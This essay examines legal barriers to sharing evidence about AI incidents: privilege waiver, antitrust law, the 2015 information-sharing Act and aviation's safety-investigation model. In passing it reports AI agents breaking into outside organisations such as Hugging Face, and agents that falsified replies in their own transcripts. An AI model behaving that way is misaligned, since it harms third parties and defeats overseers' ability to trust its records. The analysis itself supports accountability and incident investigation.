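During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers if their main purpose was legal advice (attorney–client privilege). It can usually also withhold documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit (the work-product doctrine). Losing these protections is called waiver, and it typically happens when the company shows the material to someone else. Showing it to almost any outsider can waive attorney–client privilege. Work-product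 protection usually survives unless the recipient is an opponent in the lawsuit or is likely to pass the material to one.

Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection don't ordinarily cover a transcript. The scaffold records it automatically, whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit, and sending a copy to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. These protections matter for documents that explain the transcripts, such as a security firm's report or a memo on why nobody acted on an alert.

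Courts have often refused to protect even those. In 2019 an intruder exposed the data of 106 million people who had applied to the bank Capital One, and the bank's lawyers called in the security firm Mandiant. According to the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, the court's test required that litigation be a real likelihood when the document was written, and that the company show it would not have produced essentially the same document anyway. Capital One failed the second part. It had hired Mandiant in 2015 to help with any future breach, and Hutnik (2020) notes that the analysis it requested after the breach was the same as in the 2015 contract. Mandiant's report had also gone to many non-legal employees, external auditors and regulators, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020). A magistrate judge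 ordered Capital One to hand over the report, and a district judge upheld the order on 25 June 2020 (National Law Review, 2020).

The law firm Clark Hill said it had run two separate investigations of a breach. According to JD Supra, one security company, eSentire, looked into how the breach had happened, while another, Duff & Phelps, gathered information for the firm's outside lawyers. When a former client, Guo Wengui, sued over the breach, Clark Hill handed over eSentire's material and withheld the rest. Judge James Boasberg was not persuaded that the second investigation was separate. He read the Duff & Phelps report privately and concluded that Clark Hill would have needed substantially the same document in the normal course of business, according to Business Law Today's *Wengui v. Clark Hill*. The firm had also given the report to its IT staff and the FBI, which counted against it. In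 January 2021 he rejected both of the firm's claims to protection, as *Court Chips Away at Privilege Protections for Cyber Forensic Reports* (Pastore, Dembosky and colleagues, 2021) explains.

Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, lost a similar dispute that July. Its lawyers had hired the investigators Kroll the day after the first security alerts. Hunton's *Another Court Deems Forensic Investigation Report Neither Privileged Nor Work Product Protected* points out that the contract's stated purpose was to find out whether unauthorised activity had compromised sensitive data. A company that doesn't yet know whether it has had a breach can hardly be commissioning a report because it expects to be sued over one. Kroll was also supposed to help Rutter's IT staff find and fix weaknesses, according to Kennedys' *Another holding that a data breach forensics report is not privileged*, so the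 court didn't accept that the main purpose was legal advice. Two months later, McGuireWoods (2021) wrote that only a handful of companies had succeeded in claiming work-product protection for a breach investigation.

Lawyers responded by advising companies to put less in writing and show it to fewer people. After the Clark Hill ruling, LexBlog recommended sharing the lawyers' forensic report only with people who needed it for legal advice, and warned that even giving it to the police could waive privilege. It also advised leaving out recommendations for repairs, so that the report "focuses on assisting counsel, not improving data security".

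Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) found the same habits when they interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. Lawyers often told forensic firms not to put recommendations in writing, and sometimes not to write a report at all. This is good evidence that fear of lawsuits reduces sharing, although it relies on people's accounts of their own practice and doesn't compare companies with and without protection.

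AI developers face similar choices. OpenAI retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, which may help it claim protection for CrowdStrike's analysis. But OpenAI probably needed much of that analysis anyway to stop its agents, and a court might treat it as the court in Virginia treated Mandiant's report. If the analysis is protected, giving it to Hugging Face would especially risk waiving that protection, because an organisation that an agent has attacked is a potential opponent in court. The victim has the most practical use for an explanation, but a developer's lawyers are also most likely to object to sharing it with the victim. The developer can avoid the waiver problem by sending the relevant tool calls without its lawyers' commentary, though the victim could still use them in a lawsuit.

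### Sharing with competitors

Competition law adds a different risk when the recipient is a rival developer. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts can treat an exchange of sensitive information between competitors as part of such an agreement. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a 2014 joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. For example, the fingerprint of a malicious file doesn't reveal a company's prices or plans.

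A transcript from an unreleased model can reveal enough about the model's abilities and budget for rivals to decide how hard they need to compete. Developers would take a bigger legal risk if they read each other's transcripts and then agreed to delay their next models, even for good safety reasons. They can reduce these risks by sending the evidence to an evaluator or sharing centre, which would remove budgets and release plans before passing on attack methods and lessons. Irregular could have done this for the developers whose models attacked the same website.

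### The 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes part of the antitrust risk of sharing. It allows companies to exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or defensive measure, or to help each other investigate a threat, without breaking antitrust law, as long as they do so for cybersecurity purposes. It doesn't allow them to fix prices or exchange competitive plans. The Act also has other protections, including one against lawsuits in the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024).

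| Risk | What the Act protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | The act of sharing or receiving an indicator under the Act's rules | Claims over the break-in itself |
| Competition law | Exchanges and assistance for cybersecurity purposes | Prices, customer lists and competitive plans |
| Waiver of privilege | Indicators given to the federal government | Material given to a victim, an evaluator or a rival |
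| Public records requests | Indicators shared with federal, state or local government | The developer's own copy, which a plaintiff could probably still request |
| Regulators | Lawful activity, which officials may not regulate or punish on the basis of a shared indicator | Unlawful activity; officials may also use indicators to inform new cybersecurity rules |

The answer on public records is somewhat uncertain, because Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) gives court proceedings as an example of where the Act protects against disclosure. But the text quoted in the Code refers to laws that require disclosure of information or records, wording that doesn't clearly cover a plaintiff's request to the developer.

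All these protections depend on whether a transcript counts as an indicator. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines an indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" such things as a method of defeating a security control, the harm caused by an incident, or "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat". A break-in can be a threat whether a person or an agent carries it out, so many tool calls would qualify. Some reasoning might too, for example if it revealed what the agents planned to attack next. Training records probably would not. Sharing a whole transcript would be harder to justify, since much of it isn't necessary to describe the attack. Companies also have to remove personal information that isn't related to the threat.

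The Act was in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December. It lapsed on 30 September 2025 and again for several days early in 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). Congress then extended it twice more for short periods. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). On 3 December the Senate was still negotiating both the defence bill and the next stopgap budget. Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026) describes the plan to combine them.

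The Act's lapses and short renewals are a rough test of how much its protection matters. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that industry groups predicted serious harm and told House leaders that the government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse depended on the Act. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence about attacks, says in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he has not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

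Daniel's impression is only weak evidence, because companies may have kept sharing in the expectation that Congress would restore the protection. One Senate bill would have done so retroactively. But the protection wasn't enough to sustain the government's own indicator service, which shrank sharply while the Act was fully in force. Daniel also thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI, but that Congress should add new ones for threats such as distillation attacks.

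### How aviation separates safety from blame

Aviation has a much older and more complete system for protecting safety evidence. Its international rules are in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, maintained by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO. The sole objective of an investigation under Annex 13 is to prevent accidents, and countries must keep it separate from proceedings that apportion blame or liability. They may not release cockpit recordings, witness statements and certain other records for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

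This doesn't make anyone immune. Police, courts and regulators can investigate the same crash, but the safety investigators don't do that work for them.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena witnesses and records. Under the party system in part 831 of its regulations, it invites companies, unions and agencies to send technical experts if their staff, products or activities were involved. The Federal Aviation Administration is entitled to take part. Parties may not send lawyers or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. The parties help gather facts and can propose findings, but the board decides the probable cause. Victims' families aren't parties, although federal law requires the board to brief them before any public briefing where practicable.

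The party system brings in people who understand the equipment, but it also lets a manufacturer help interpret evidence about its own product. Lebow and colleagues at RAND warned in *Safety in the Skies* (1999) that this could create conflicts of interest when the parties expected lawsuits. The NTSB is partly protected against this because it can remove a party without losing access to the evidence. In 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal car crash in California because the company had released information about the crash, but it could still demand Tesla's records. METR had no such power at OpenAI, and worried that a harsh report might discourage future invitations.

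Section 1114 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the NTSB from publishing any part of a cockpit voice recording, but requires it to publish the parts of a written transcript that the board considers relevant. Under section 1154, if the published transcript isn't enough for a fair trial, a court can give the parties to a lawsuit access to the recording under an order restricting its use.

Section 1154 also prohibits using any part of the board's report in a lawsuit for damages. The board's regulations apply this ban to the report containing its analysis and finding of probable cause, but not to its investigators' factual reports. A victim can therefore use the facts that the investigators gathered, but has to find another expert to argue what those facts mean.

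### Whether protection raised reporting

These rules govern investigations after something has gone badly wrong, whereas the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects warnings beforehand. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood how low they were allowed to fly. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident, but United had warned only its own pilots. ASRS began in 1976, and NASA runs it because NASA has no power to punish pilots. Its staff remove names from the reports before adding them to a public database.

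The FAA's regulations prohibit it from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation. But its advisory circular on the programme promises no fine or suspension if the person meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence or qualification.
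- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

ASRS received roughly 400 reports a month at first and several thousand a month by the 2010s, and the total has passed two million. This growth doesn't prove that protection increased reporting, because air traffic also increased, electronic forms made reporting easier, and airlines began forwarding reports from their own programmes.

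Denmark comes closer to a before-and-after test. A 2001 law gave aviation staff who reported incidents confidentiality and protection from punishment. Air traffic controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before, according to *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003). But the same law made reporting compulsory, with fines for those who didn't. The increase is strong evidence that protection and compulsion together increase reporting, but it doesn't show how much protection contributed.

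The evidence also concerns individuals, who mainly worry about losing their licences and jobs. An AI company worries about paying damages, losing customers and harming its reputation, and protection from a regulator's fine doesn't prevent any of these. No comparable study has measured whether legal protection makes AI developers share more.

### What would work for AI incidents

The Open Secure AI Alliance's proposed exchange would collect confidential reports, as ASRS does, but removing names would hide the source less well in AI than in aviation. A report about a misheard instruction could come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies run tests like OpenAI's. A confidential exchange would still be useful for short warnings, and for engineers who want to report a near miss without identifying themselves to their employer.

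Cockpit recordings also contain few secrets that would help a rival build aircraft, whereas an agent's reasoning can help a rival train a model, which makes the rule on recordings attractive for AI. An investigator could keep the raw reasoning confidential but would have to publish the relevant tool calls and passages, so the developer couldn't impose a fixed limit on quotations. The NTSB can already publish trade secrets from its investigations when necessary to protect health and safety, after giving the company a chance to comment.

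Aviation's assumption that recordings are reliable is the one that transfers least well to AI. A pilot can't rewrite a flight recorder, but the July agents falsified replies in their own transcripts. Aviation recordings can still be lost. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight, and the cockpit voice recorder overwrote the relevant audio because nobody stopped it within two hours. An AI investigator would also need to preserve evidence quickly, and would need logs that the agent couldn't access.

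AI incident investigations could adopt, with little change, both the separation between safety and blame and the rule that keeps an investigator's analysis out of damages claims but leaves the facts available. Both would be much more useful if the investigator could demand evidence. If access stayed voluntary, a developer could accept protection for the records it chose to share and withhold the most damaging ones. The party system would need adjusting, because an organisation like Hugging Face is both a likely claimant and a source of technical evidence. Its engineers could take part without its lawyers, as the NTSB requires of manufacturers.

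### The case against protection

Protection can shield negligent organisations. If a law made everything in OpenAI's report unusable in court, including its admissions about missed warnings, Hugging Face would find it harder to prove that OpenAI should have acted sooner. Developers might also take fewer precautions if they expected that disclosing an incident would protect them from its consequences. The rulings lawyers dislike gave Capital One's customers and Clark Hill's former client evidence they could not easily have obtained elsewhere.

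A protection scheme depends heavily on officials who check that the company has stopped the problem. The FAA lets airlines avoid civil penalties if they promptly disclose a violation, stop it and correct the cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but it kept flying them for several more days. The FAA's supervising inspector accepted the disclosure anyway. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty only in 2008, after whistleblowers had alerted Congress.

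Several features of the aviation rules would reduce these risks in an AI scheme. The scheme could protect a developer's analysis of what went wrong but leave the transcripts and logs open to discovery. It could exclude deliberate violations from protection and require the developer to preserve its records, warn affected parties and let investigators check the repairs. Engineers who report honestly could get stronger protection than their company, since they have more to lose and less control over the precautions.

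The deadline should start when the developer should have known about the incident, as it does for pilots. Anthropic sent its first notices in July, within days of finding the break-ins, so a 10-day limit counted from discovery would have protected it even though some of them dated from April. Under the pilots' rule, Anthropic would have had to explain why it had not searched those transcripts sooner. A developer that avoided reading its transcripts would risk losing the protection.

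Even a careful scheme could leave victims with little money, because facts alone may not prove negligence. The Montreal Convention of 1999 reduces this problem for international air passengers. If an accident kills or injures a passenger, the airline can't avoid liability for proven damages up to about $200,000 by showing that it wasn't at fault. A similar rule for AI could require developers to pay what an affected party spends on investigating the break-in, replacing credentials and warning customers, even if nobody proves negligence. Hugging Face could then recover those costs without OpenAI's private analysis, and OpenAI would have less reason to withhold it.
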